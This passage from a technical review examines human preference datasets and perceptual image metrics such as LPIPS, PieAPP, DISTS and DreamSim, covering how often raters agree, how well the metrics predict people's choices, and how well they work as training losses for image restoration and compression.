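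A tolerance of 0.15 is still wide. If 60% of people prefer one image in a pair, the measured share can be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Halving the tolerance would take about four times as many responses, because the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Collecting 40 responses for every pair is expensive, so Prashnani and colleagues left some pairs out. Most of their training pairs come from groups of 15 distorted versions of one photograph, and each group has 105 possible pairs. They showed workers only 75 of these, enough for each image to appear in 10 comparisons. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each image by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable, and used the scores to calculate the preference proportions for the other 30 pairs. In total, workers judged 62,280 of the 81,480 pairs, giving about 2.5 million responses. Judging the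 remaining pairs would have taken almost 770,000 more.

In tests by Prashnani and colleagues, the calculated proportions gave the wrong favourite only 0.06% of the time. But these proportions fit the Bradley–Terry model by construction, so they can't show a circular preference or any other departure from it. For the test set, the team had workers judge every pair.

Which design is better depends on the use. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people prefer one kind of damage to another, averaged over many photographs. The true share varies between photographs with variance $v$, and a single vote adds noise with a variance of about $s = p(1-p)$. With $m$ pairs and $n$ votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

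$$\frac{1}{m}\left(v+\frac{s}{n}\right)=\frac{vn+s}{mn}$$

For a fixed total of $mn$ votes, this is smallest when $n = 1$, because a vote on a new pair also samples a new photograph, which a second vote on the same pair does not. Repeated votes make sense when new pairs are expensive. If preparing a pair costs as much as $c$ votes, the best number of votes per pair is $\sqrt{cs/v}$. With $p = 0.8$, a standard deviation of 0.2 between photographs and $c = 1$, that comes to two votes, as in BAPPS. Forty votes per pair would be best only if preparing each pair cost as much as 400 votes.

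The numbers in this example are invented, and a scoring network learns much more than one average, but the same trade-off applies. Precision is worthwhile when someone needs to know about particular pairs, for example to check whether the Bradley–Terry model holds or to distinguish a 60% preference from a 50% one.

### How well one person predicts another

Raters disagree, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a share $p$ of raters would choose image A. Two raters picked at random both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

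$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If 80% of raters prefer the same image in a pair ($p = 0.8$), two raters chosen at random agree with probability $0.64 + 0.04$, or 68%. A metric can exceed this number, although researchers often use it as the human ceiling. For example, a metric that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with 80% of the raters. A metric with "superhuman" accuracy may therefore just predict raters' choices better than a single rater does.

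Zhang and colleagues report an average human score of 73.9% on BAPPS, ranging from 67.1% for video-deblurring outputs to 84.4% for distortions produced by neural networks.

These figures are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues describe putting the observed share of votes into the formula, and each test pair has only five votes. The formula therefore compares each rater with all five raters, including themselves, so one comparison in five is a guaranteed match. If all five raters tossed coins, the expected score would be 60% instead of 50%. Removing the self-matches lowers 73.9% to $1 - 0.261/0.8$, or about 67%. A metric's score includes no self-matches, so comparing it with the published human score understates how well the metric does.

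An average agreement rate also doesn't determine what share of votes the best possible metric could match. If raters split 85 to 15 on every pair, two raters agree about 75% of the time, and the best metric would match 85% of the votes. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and choose at random on the rest, two raters also agree 75% of the time, but the best metric would match only 75% of the votes.

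### "Closer to the original" and "which do you prefer"

In BAPPS and PieAPP, raters chose the copy closer to the original, whether or not it looked better. A copy that improved on a dull photograph would therefore count as worse than an exact copy, and no copy could rank above the original.

The original photograph can lose when raters are asked a different question. *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents RefSR-18K, a dataset for super-resolution, the task of turning a small or blurry picture into a large, sharp one. Raters see the low-resolution picture and rank four high-resolution versions, sometimes including the original photograph, by how faithful they are to it and how natural they look. A blurry tiger sharpened into a cat is unfaithful, and twisted window frames look unnatural. When the two criteria conflict, raters use their own judgement. They preferred the output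 of a program called LucidFlux to the original in 14.2% of comparisons, and the output of another program, HYPIR, in 12.8%. Some of these choices may be mistakes, but a metric that gives the original a perfect score, as PieAPP does, can't represent any that are genuine.

Raters of text-to-image output have to weigh how well an image fits the prompt against how good it looks. Researchers often give them written rules about which matters more. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) told annotators that realism and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt. Their rules follow OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT almost clause by clause, but replace truthfulness with realism and helpfulness with matching the prompt.

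*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) gives similar guidance for its dataset, HPD v2. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears should rank above a blurry, malformed cat, even though the ears don't match the prompt. When two images look about equally good, the one that matches the prompt better should rank higher.

The "human preferences" in these datasets therefore partly reflect what researchers told labellers to prioritise. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

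Kirstain and colleagues set no such rules. Users of their app write a prompt, see two images and choose one, and a new image then replaces the rejected one. The users know what they had in mind, while an outside rater can only guess. When friends and colleagues of the researchers judged the same pairs, they matched the users' choices 68.0% of the time, against 56.8% for random guessing. (Guessing can score above 50% because a correctly guessed tie earns a full point and a wrongly guessed one earns half.) Asking more outsiders wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because some of it comes from intentions that the prompt doesn't express.

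Using volunteers gives researchers less control over the data. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. The app's developers required a login, banned people who judged implausibly fast and initially limited each user to 1,000 interactions. A later release has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

People who rate language-model outputs also choose which they prefer. In OpenAI's 2020 study, raters chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and could check both against the post. For InstructGPT in 2022, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. In HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025, annotators also say how much better the preferred answer is. Its prompts cover science, programming and several languages, so many need raters with relevant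 expertise, whereas almost anyone can tell which of two image patches is blurrier.

### Comparing sizes and agreement rates

HPD v3, the most recent large image dataset here, adds high-quality photographs and images from newer generators to HPD v2 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *HPSv3*). The table compares it with the others.

| Dataset | What raters did | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPPS | Chose the patch closer to the original | 484,000 votes | 73.9% (about 67% without self-matches) |
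| PieAPP | Chose the image more similar to the original | About 2.5 million votes on 62,280 pairs | – |
| RefSR-18K | Ranked four versions by faithfulness and naturalness | 4,699 groups | 84.7% |
| ImageReward | Ranked four to nine images by written rules | 136,892 pairs | 65.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | Chose between images for their own prompt | 583,747 pairs | 68.0% (outsiders with users) |
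| HPD v2 | Ranked images by looks and fit to the prompt | 798,090 choices | 78.1% |
| HPD v3 | Chose the preferred image | 1.17 million pairs | 76.5% (a different measure) |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Chose the better summary | About 65,000 pairs | 73% (between researchers) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranked four to nine answers | About 33,000 prompts | 73% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Chose the better answer and said by how much | About 40,000 pairs | – |

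The dataset sizes are counts of different things. The 645,090 choices in HPD v2's training set come from 107,515 rankings of four images, each by one person. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and these aren't independent. One misplaced image can make up to three of them wrong, and a ranking can never contain a cycle, even if the person's preferences do. OpenAI had a related problem with InstructGPT. When the pairs from all the rankings were shuffled together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from one prompt at the same time. For testing, Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each group of images. BAPPS also used few raters per item for training and more for testing.

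Agreement rates are even harder to compare, because they depend on the pairs as much as on the raters. In HPD v2, raters agreed 93% of the time when one image came from GLIDE, an early generator, and the other from the much better Stable Diffusion 2.0. For some pairs of evenly matched generators, they agreed only 62% of the time. All the images in ImageReward's test set come from Stable Diffusion, which probably explains much of its low agreement rate. Xu and colleagues themselves agreed with one another only 71.2% of the time, so the low rate isn't evidence that their annotators were worse.

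Selection raises agreement rates. Song and colleagues rejected about half of their applicants for disagreeing with experts, then removed groups in which the candidate images looked nearly identical or the annotators disagreed substantially. Their 84.7% agreement rate covers only the annotators and groups that remained. Agreement fell to 81.8% on a second test set, where half of each group came from two programs outside the original pool.

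Ma and colleagues went further with HPD v3, requiring applicants to match the established answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from a set that 20 professional artists had judged. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the dataset, and only pairs with confidence above 95% were used for training. Pairs from the image generator Midjourney instead use its users' own selections. By their measure, agreement is 76.5% for HPD v3 and 59.9% for HPD v2. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% for HPD v2, so the two papers' agreement figures aren't comparable.

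Removing contested pairs gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the evidence about small differences in quality and differences in taste. A scoring model trained only on clear cases has to extrapolate to estimate the difference between two images of similar quality. That matters once a generator has improved, because most of its outputs are then similar in quality.

The number of judgements needed also depends on the kinds of images the score will be used on. Zhang and colleagues considered 300,000 judgements nearly enough for the kinds of damage in their training set, because the best network fitted to them came within about a point of the human score. For generated images, more data still helped. Xu and colleagues raised their model's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1% by going from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts. Song and colleagues increased their training data from 1,000 groups to the full set,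 which raised their model's agreement with raters from 81.2% to 85.0%, and from 76.6% to 80.2% on the test set with the two added programs. Even with all the data, the model did worse on programs it hadn't seen, and raters will have to judge new outputs as generators change.

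## Prediction tests: how well fitted objectives match people's choices

To test a fitted objective, researchers hold back some judgements and count how often the objective picks the image that people picked. BAPPS has five judgements for each test pair and gives partial credit. If four of the five raters chose patch A, a metric that picks A scores 80% and one that picks B scores 20%. Guessing averages 50%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) gives figures for each test set, which suggest that a metric that always picked the majority's choice would average about 80%. In practice, metrics can't reach even that, because which patch wins a majority of five raters depends partly on luck. Most results on BAPPS therefore fall in a narrow band, and a gain of one point means more than it would on a scale from 0 to 100.

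### How LPIPS works

LPIPS is a deep-feature distance computed from several layers of an existing image classifier, such as AlexNet or VGG. At each position in a layer, the original's activations form one vector, with a number for each channel, and the damaged patch's form another. LPIPS scales both vectors to length 1, subtracts one from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and squares and adds the results. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

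$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{i}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,i})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_i$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0,i}$ are the scaled activations of the original $x$ and the damaged patch $x_0$ at position $i$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of positions, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel.

If a position has only two channels, with activations of (3, 4) in the original and (4, 3) in the damaged patch, scaling to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the squared difference is 0.08, and setting one weight to zero halves it. A damaged patch with activations (6, 8) would have a distance of zero, because scaling removes any change that multiplies all the channels by the same factor.

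People choose between patches but don't supply distances, so Zhang and colleagues used a second, very small network to learn the weights from those choices. It takes the distances of the two damaged patches, $d_0$ and $d_1$, passes them through two layers of 32 units, and outputs the predicted share of people who choose one of them. Training reduces the cross-entropy between this prediction and the actual votes, using backpropagation through the small network to adjust the weights $w_l$. The Bradley–Terry model would use only the difference $d_0-d_1$. The small network uses both distances, so a difference of 0.1 can affect its prediction more when both distortions are mild than when both are severe. The small network isn't needed after training, because the metric's predicted choice is the patch with the smaller distance.

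For AlexNet, this procedure fits 1,152 channel weights to the human judgements. About half ended up at exactly zero, so much of the effect of the judgements was to exclude channels. The share of zeros falls from layer to layer, from 79.7% in the first to 27.7% in the last.

### Fitting a few weights or the whole network

Before any fitting, three classifiers agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, averaged over all six BAPPS test sets. Squared pixel error, SSIM and another hand-designed metric scored between 63.1% and 63.8%. Zhang and colleagues then compared three ways of using the judgements: fitting only the channel weights (1,472 of them for VGG), adjusting the whole network from its classifier weights, and training the same kind of network from random values. The training pairs contained only synthetic distortions, while the more demanding test used outputs of real programs for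 super-resolution, frame interpolation, deblurring and colourisation.

| Version | AlexNet, synthetic distortions | AlexNet, real programs | VGG, synthetic distortions | VGG, real programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfitted features | 76.8% | 65.0% | 75.7% | 62.6% |
| Channel weights only | 78.7% | 65.3% | 79.4% | 64.1% |
| Whole network adjusted | 80.6% | 64.3% | 81.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained from scratch | 80.2% | 65.2% | 80.8% | 64.6% |

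Fitting the channel weights added 0.3 points on real programs for AlexNet, 1.5 for VGG and 1.1 for SqueezeNet, a much smaller network. Adjusting the whole network worked better than fitting only the channel weights on the distortions used in training, but worse on real programs, where the adjusted AlexNet scored below its unfitted features.

The table does not fully support the conclusion people often draw from this result, that a metric should learn as little as possible from human judgements. For VGG, adjusting all the weights still beat the unfitted features by 1.4 points, and the network trained from scratch transferred best. Zhang and colleagues' claim that direct fitting failed to generalise seems too harsh, since their from-scratch networks came within a point of the lightly fitted ones. Light fitting's popularity is reasonable, since it needed the least training of the three fitting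 methods and never did much harm.

Humans scored 82.6% on the synthetic distortions and 69.5% on real programs. Excluding each rater's matches with their own vote lowers these scores to roughly 78% and 62%. Every fitted version in the table beat these lower scores, so each predicted a rater's choice better than another rater would.

### Matching LPIPS without human labels

If good features achieve most of a fitted metric's accuracy on their own, better features might make the human judgements unnecessary. Several groups have built metrics that perform nearly as well as LPIPS on BAPPS without being fitted to people's choices.

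In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 image classifiers and used each one's unweighted features as a metric. Metric quality rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell. A large modern network that classified 66.3% of small test images correctly scored 67.2% on BAPPS, while a six-layer network with far lower accuracy scored 69.1%. Shallow networks whose training stopped after a few passes through the data scored highest, at 70.2%, equal to the best version of LPIPS. Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline but couldn't confirm any.

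PIM, the metric in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), learns from pairs of video frames a thirtieth of a second apart. Its network learns to keep the information the two frames share and discard the rest, on the theory that human vision also concentrates on what persists over time. PIM averaged 69.1% on BAPPS, against 69.5% for LPIPS. On entries in a 2020 image-compression contest, PIM's ranking was slightly closer to the human ranking than LPIPS's was, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.85 in absolute value (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). PSNR's ranking had a weak negative correlation with the human one.

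LASI, a metric by Severo and colleagues, requires no training. For each pixel, it finds the combination of the 12 nearest preceding values that best predicts the pixels seen so far, giving more weight to nearby ones. The combination's 12 coefficients describe the local pattern, and the distance between two images is the average difference between their coefficients. LASI's scores on the six BAPPS test sets average 68.4%, about five points above MS-SSIM.

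A general-purpose vision-language model, which reads both images and text, can predict people's choices about as well as LPIPS. Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VLIC*, showed BAPPS images to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked which version was closer to the original. Its answers matched people's choices 69.4% of the time without any examples of those choices, against 69.6% for LPIPS.

These results strongly suggest that little of LPIPS's accuracy comes from its fitted weights, but they don't show that human judgements are unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues found their 70.2% networks by scoring hundreds of candidates on BAPPS, so they still relied on human choices to select the best ones. Replacing PIM's multi-scale front end with a plain VGG network, and using only that network's output, cut its score to 57.3%, so PIM's design also mattered a great deal. Without BAPPS, nobody would have known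 which design to keep. A hand-written formula, a video model and a chatbot all finish within two points of one another, which may mean that the test can no longer distinguish well between them.

### PieAPP and the advantage of playing at home

PieAPP, a Bradley–Terry network described earlier, fits all of its parameters to human judgements, not just channel weights. It divides an image into patches and runs each patch, along with the matching patch of the original image, through 11 convolutional layers. One small network then turns the difference between their features into an error, and a second computes the patch's weight in the average of these errors.

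Prashnani and colleagues tested PieAPP on 40 photographs and 31 kinds of distortion, none of which appeared in training. They reported separate results for clear-cut pairs, where more than 65% of people preferred the same image. PieAPP picked the wrong image in 9.25% of these pairs. The next best metric, an older neural network, was wrong in 24.85%, and SSIM in about 34%. Across all pairs, PieAPP was wrong in 16.6%. The comparison didn't include LPIPS, which was published the same year.

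PieAPP's data and pairwise training account for more than two thirds of its lead over the runner-up. When Prashnani and colleagues used them to retrain the runner-up's network, its error on clear-cut pairs fell from 24.85% to about 13.6%. Because the network stayed the same, this is the best evidence in this group of papers that human judgements can matter a lot.

However, the test pairs came from the same project as the training pairs, with the same instructions to raters and the same style of distortion. PieAPP loses its lead on BAPPS, where Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity*, measured 65.9% for PieAPP, 69.2% for LPIPS and 64.0% for SSIM. On the BAPPS distortions made by neural networks, PieAPP scored 77.0%, below the 80.1% of plain PSNR. PieAPP did better than LPIPS on the older TID2013 dataset, with a rank correlation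 with people's scores of 0.876 against 0.670. Other researchers have measured 0.838 for LPIPS on the same images, so details such as the choice of network matter too. Each metric did well on the kind of data it came from, and a distortion that is new to a network can still resemble ones it has seen.

### DISTS, DreamSim and other kinds of similarity

LPIPS and PieAPP both compare features position by position. Two photographs of the same lawn have no blades of grass in matching places, so both metrics put them far apart, although a viewer would hardly care which one they saw. Ding and colleagues designed DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) to tolerate this. It computes VGG features, keeps the original pixels as an extra layer, and makes two SSIM-like comparisons for every channel:

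$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1},\qquad s=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

The averages, variances and covariance now cover the whole image instead of a small window. The term $l$ compares only how strongly a channel responds on average, which stays nearly the same when one patch of grass replaces another. The term $s$ compares where the channel responds, so it changes when edges move. The distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of these terms, $D=1-\sum(\alpha\, l+\beta\, s)$.

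With 1,475 channels, DISTS has 2,950 weights to fit, while the VGG filters stay fixed. The researchers fit the weights to make DISTS reproduce people's quality ratings for about 10,000 distorted images and give a small distance between two patches cut from the same texture. The second goal needs no raters, because the researchers assume that such patches look alike.

DISTS scored 68.9% on BAPPS, which it had not been trained on, about the same as LPIPS. It did much better than LPIPS on textures. Ten people ranked altered versions of ten textures, including new crops of the same material, by similarity to the original. DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.910 with their rankings, compared with 0.718 for PieAPP and 0.392 for LPIPS. Ding and colleagues built this test around the ability they had trained for, but DISTS also led on another group's texture dataset, with 0.923 against 0.715 and 0.663.

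Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed *DreamSim* to compare whole images that differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100,000 groups of three images, using one short prompt per group, and asked online workers which of two images was more like the third. They kept only the 20,019 groups with at least six votes, all for the same image.

The metric joins the outputs of three large pretrained networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one vector per image and measures the angle between vectors. Its training loss penalizes the metric unless the image people chose is closer by a fixed margin. To avoid overfitting, Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them, equal in size to about 0.67% of each network's parameters.

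| Metric | Agreement on held-out groups |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| DISTS | 86.0% |
| Three networks joined, unfitted | 90.8% |
| Same, with a small fitted network on top | 93.4% |
| Same, fitted with LoRA (DreamSim) | 96.2% |

Here fitting removed more than half of the remaining errors. LoRA also did better than adjusting every parameter, so the best amount of fitting lay between adjusting a handful of weights, as LPIPS does, and adjusting the whole network. The scores can't be compared with those on BAPPS, because discarding every group on which raters disagreed raises the maximum possible score to 100%.

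Fitting on these judgements also raised rank correlation with people's scores on TID2013 from 0.757 to 0.814, even though none of the training images had blur or noise added. It lowered agreement on a dataset about which objects belong to similar categories. The networks had learned from the judgements to put more weight on appearance and less on meaning, as the raters had. Fitting thus seems to add more when the desired kind of similarity is further from what the features already capture, as it is for lawns or poses compared with low-level damage to small patches.

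### Outputs of newer generators

Most of these metrics were trained on blur, noise, compression and the output of 2010s neural networks. Current super-resolution programs often use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step and can invent sharp, plausible detail. In *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected more than 205,000 ratings of 14,000 super-resolution images, 10,000 from ten diffusion-based programs and the rest from four older ones. The table shows their rank correlations alongside the earlier results from Ding and colleagues.

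| Metric | BAPPS agreement | TID2013 | New texture test | Older super-resolution | Diffusion super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3% | 0.687 | – | 0.630 | 0.257 |
| SSIM | 64.0% | 0.727 | 0.307 | 0.597 | 0.271 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 69.2% | 0.670 | 0.392 | 0.763 | 0.300 |
| PieAPP | 65.9% | 0.876 | 0.718 | 0.567 | 0.214 |
| DISTS | 68.9% | 0.830 | 0.910 | 0.751 | 0.232 |

On diffusion outputs, the fitted metrics lost nearly all their advantage over PSNR, and two of them did worse than PSNR. Across all 51 metric configurations, the median correlation dropped from 0.65 to 0.27. Fine-tuning LPIPS on super-resolution data (though not on these ratings) didn't help much. The AlexNet version's correlation went from 0.28 to 0.29, and the VGG version's went from 0.30 to 0.27.

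Part of the drop comes from a mismatch between what people judged and what LPIPS measures. Kukuzei and colleagues showed raters only the finished image, so an attractive image could get top marks even if its details were invented, whereas LPIPS measures closeness to an original. This hardly mattered with older programs, because an output that looked good was usually close to the original. *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation* (2025) adds that the best programs now produce images that look better than some of the originals in standard test sets. But the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because metrics that don't use an original also failed. The correlation for the one that did best on older programs fell from 0.813 to 0.415. If the diffusion outputs were closer to one another in quality, that alone would lower every correlation.

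LPIPS no longer tracks appearance, and it seems to track faithfulness poorly too. *VHA* (2026) tests something close to faithfulness, with 200 participants rating invented detail in 540 images from six generative super-resolution methods. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.083 for LPIPS, 0.066 for DISTS and 0.162 for PSNR. With 540 images, the first two are barely distinguishable from zero. In *GigaBench* (2026), which compares methods on enormous photographs, LPIPS ranked the families of methods in the same order as PSNR, but people preferred a different family.

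These comparisons didn't include DreamSim. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026), it was more consistent than LPIPS and DISTS at rating two crops of a real texture as closer than a crop and a generated imitation. That study assumed people would judge them the same way but didn't test this. *CLPIPS* (2026) refits LPIPS to people's own rankings of AI-generated images, on the grounds that a general metric can't reproduce judgements that vary by task and user.

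### Reward models for text

A language reward model also starts from a pretrained network, but developers usually train most or all of its parameters on the preference data, whereas LPIPS adjusts only one or two thousand. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a language model with six billion parameters, replaced its word-predicting output with a single score, and trained it on the labellers' rankings.

The difference makes sense because subtracting one image's network features from another's gives a usable distance before any human ratings are collected, whereas a pretrained language model has no comparable score for how good an answer is. Preference data is therefore needed to create that score as well as calibrate it.

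Reward models agree with people to a similar degree. InstructGPT's reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose rankings they were trained on and 69.6% of the time for other labellers, close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another. This test used new labellers but the same kind of output. The diffusion results show that predictions can get much worse when the kind of output changes.

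## Training experiments: using a fitted objective as the loss

Two metrics that predict people's choices equally well can lead to very different images when used as training losses. Comparing them as losses means training networks on each metric and asking people to judge the resulting images.

### A codec's loss, term by term

HiFiC, the codec that Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, introduced, has a typical loss. With $x$ for the original, $y$ for its compressed code and $\hat x$ for the decoded picture, training minimises

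$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,r(y)+k_M\,\text{MSE}(x,\hat x)+k_P\,\text{LPIPS}(x,\hat x)-\beta\log D(\hat x,y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the number of bits and $D$ is a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a picture is an original rather than a decoded copy. The last term is close to zero when this probability is close to 1 for $\hat x$, and grows as the probability falls. Training alternates between one step on the codec and one step on the discriminator.

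The weights are $k_M\approx 0.0023$, $k_P=1$ and $\beta=0.15$. The terms have different units, so the weights don't show which one matters most. The weight on bits, $\lambda$, switches between two values. For the smallest files, it is 2 when the code exceeds its target size and 1/16 otherwise. This switching keeps file sizes close enough to compare different losses fairly.

To lower the loss, the training procedure has to know how each decoder weight $\theta$ affects it. For the LPIPS term, the chain rule gives

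$$\frac{\partial\,\text{LPIPS}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\,\text{LPIPS}}{\partial\hat x}\cdot\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial\theta}$$

Backpropagation computes the first factor by working from the distance back through the layers of the LPIPS network to the pixels. This gives one number per pixel and colour, which is the change in the distance if that colour's value at that pixel rises slightly. The second factor passes this on to the decoder. The LPIPS network stays frozen, so training can lower the distance only by changing the picture. People's judgements affect the gradient through the fitted channel weights, so a change that alters only channels with zero weight produces no gradient. The LPIPS gradient at a pixel depends on the surrounding pattern, whereas the MSE gradient depends only on the error at that pixel.

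Rounding the code to whole numbers would stop the gradient from reaching the encoder, because a small change in a value usually doesn't change what it rounds to. Mentzer and colleagues therefore round the code when they compute the picture, but treat rounding as if it left the values unchanged when they calculate gradients.

They also removed terms to see what each one prevents. Without LPIPS, the pictures had an obvious grid pattern. An unfitted VGG feature distance left some of the grid visible, and LPIPS reduced it further. Training collapsed when they dropped both MSE and LPIPS and let the encoder keep learning. They attribute most of the stability to MSE. Without the adversarial term, pictures were less sharp and some had faint repetitive patterns. The bit term is needed because storing more data is the easiest way to lower all the other terms.

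Fourteen people then made 4,876 pairwise comparisons among nine versions of each of 20 photographs, choosing the version closer to the original. HiFiC beat the same codec without the adversarial term on 19 of the 20 photographs, at almost the same file size. The exception was full of small text. The codec without the adversarial term won on 19 photographs against one trained on MSE alone, but those two codecs differed in network design too.

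Adding the adversarial term made both MSE and LPIPS worse on average, though LPIPS only slightly. Yet when people were asked which copy was closer to the original, they tended to choose the one from the codec with the adversarial term.

Tatwawadi and colleagues had to add terms to PICO to reduce faults that this mixture leaves. Perceptual and adversarial losses are largely insensitive to gradual changes in colour, so neighbouring tiles came out in slightly different shades. An absolute-error loss at several resolutions halved the error across tile boundaries. For text, they halved the error by using a detector to find the letters, penalising pixel errors heavily there and turning the adversarial term down.

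### Recovering an image from its score

With so many terms in the loss, it is hard to tell what the fitted distance contributes. The recovery test by Ding and colleagues, described at the start, isolates that contribution because it uses a single metric as the whole loss and adjusts the pixels directly by gradient descent.

Optimising an image with MS-SSIM, DISTS or either of two hand-designed metrics recovered the original. Optimising with PieAPP did not, although PieAPP predicts people's choices well. When the starting image was a JPEG, minimising its PieAPP distance to the original made it look worse.

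Ding and colleagues attribute this to many-to-one functions, which give different images the same internal description. This can go wrong, for example, in a hypothetical metric that describes two neighbouring pixels only by the size of the gap between their values. The metric's distance between two images is the squared difference between their gaps.

| Pair of pixels | Gap | Metric's distance | MSE |
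|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 60, 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed copy: 81, 79 | 2 | 1,444 | 441 |
| Copy after optimisation: 100, 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Much brighter pair: 200, 240 | 40 | 0 | 19,600 |

In the compressed copy the left pixel is slightly brighter, so gradient descent widens the gap in that direction until it reaches 40. The distance is now zero, but the edge is reversed and the pixel error has more than tripled.

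This metric also ignores overall brightness, so gradient descent leaves the pair's average at its starting value of 80. That value was already correct in the compressed copy, but probably would not be in random noise. Ding and colleagues saw a similar effect in real images, where optimizing the faulty metrics recovered more structure from a JPEG than from noise. They attributed this to the JPEG's roughly correct local brightness.

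Real networks lose information by shrinking their layers and setting negative activations to zero, so two very different images can have the same features. Blur, noise and compression rarely produce such pairs, so this does little harm in a prediction test, but an optimiser can produce them.

### Eleven metrics on four tasks

For their main experiment, Ding and colleagues dropped PieAPP and other metrics that had done badly or were near-duplicates. They kept ten and added the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the pixel errors. They trained 44 networks, one for each metric on each of four tasks: noise removal, blur removal, fourfold enlargement and compression. Within a task, every network had the same design and the same initial training on MAE, and was then fine-tuned on a single metric.

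Of the 44 networks, 43 scored better on the metric they were trained on than the other ten networks for the same task. The optimisation therefore worked, and any ugly results are probably caused by the metric. The networks processed 20 photographs, which gave 4,400 pairs of results. Twenty-five people saw pairs on either side of the original and chose the better image, with at least five judgements per pair. The table gives the Bradley–Terry scores from these choices, where a one-point lead means people prefer an image about 73% of the time. The last column shows how well each metric predicts ratings in the TID2013 dataset.

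| Metric used as the loss | Noise removal | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression | Correlation with TID2013 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 | 0.830 |
| LPIPS | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 | 0.670 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 0.816 |
| MAE | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 | – |
| MAD | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.740 |
| NLPD | 0.37 | −0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.808 |
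| CW-SSIM | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 | 0.725 |
| FSIM | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 | 0.851 |
| VIF | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 | 0.654 |
| VSI | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 | 0.889 |
| GMSD | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 | 0.823 |

A metric that predicts ratings well does not necessarily work well as a loss. VSI, which gives more weight to the parts of an image that attract attention, has the highest correlation with ratings, yet networks trained on it did worse than those trained on plain MAE in all four tasks. LPIPS has the second-lowest correlation but came first or second in three tasks. MS-SSIM predicts ratings far better than MAE, but its lead over MAE as a loss corresponds to people preferring its results only 51% to 54% of the time. That lead wasn't statistically significant in any task, though twenty photographs are too few to rule out a small advantage.

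DISTS and LPIPS no longer led in noise removal. Both reward fine texture, and Ding and colleagues noticed that networks trained with them as losses sometimes left noise in smooth areas, as if it were texture. MAE and MS-SSIM favour smooth results, which is usually right for a noisy image but wrong for a blurred one.

The faults in the images often matched what a metric leaves out. FSIM, VSI and GMSD rely heavily on the strength of local edges, and training on them produced ripples around edges. Networks trained on VIF exaggerated contrast. GMSD ignores brightness, and networks trained on it produced images that were too dark. Standard rating datasets contain few faults of this kind, so tests on them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

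PieAPP is good at evaluating other systems' images, but the recovery test suggests it would be a bad loss. On the compressed images from this experiment, it matched 82.2% of people's votes, against 83.4% for LPIPS. None of the networks that produced these images had been trained with PieAPP as the loss, so its blind spots had little effect on this result.

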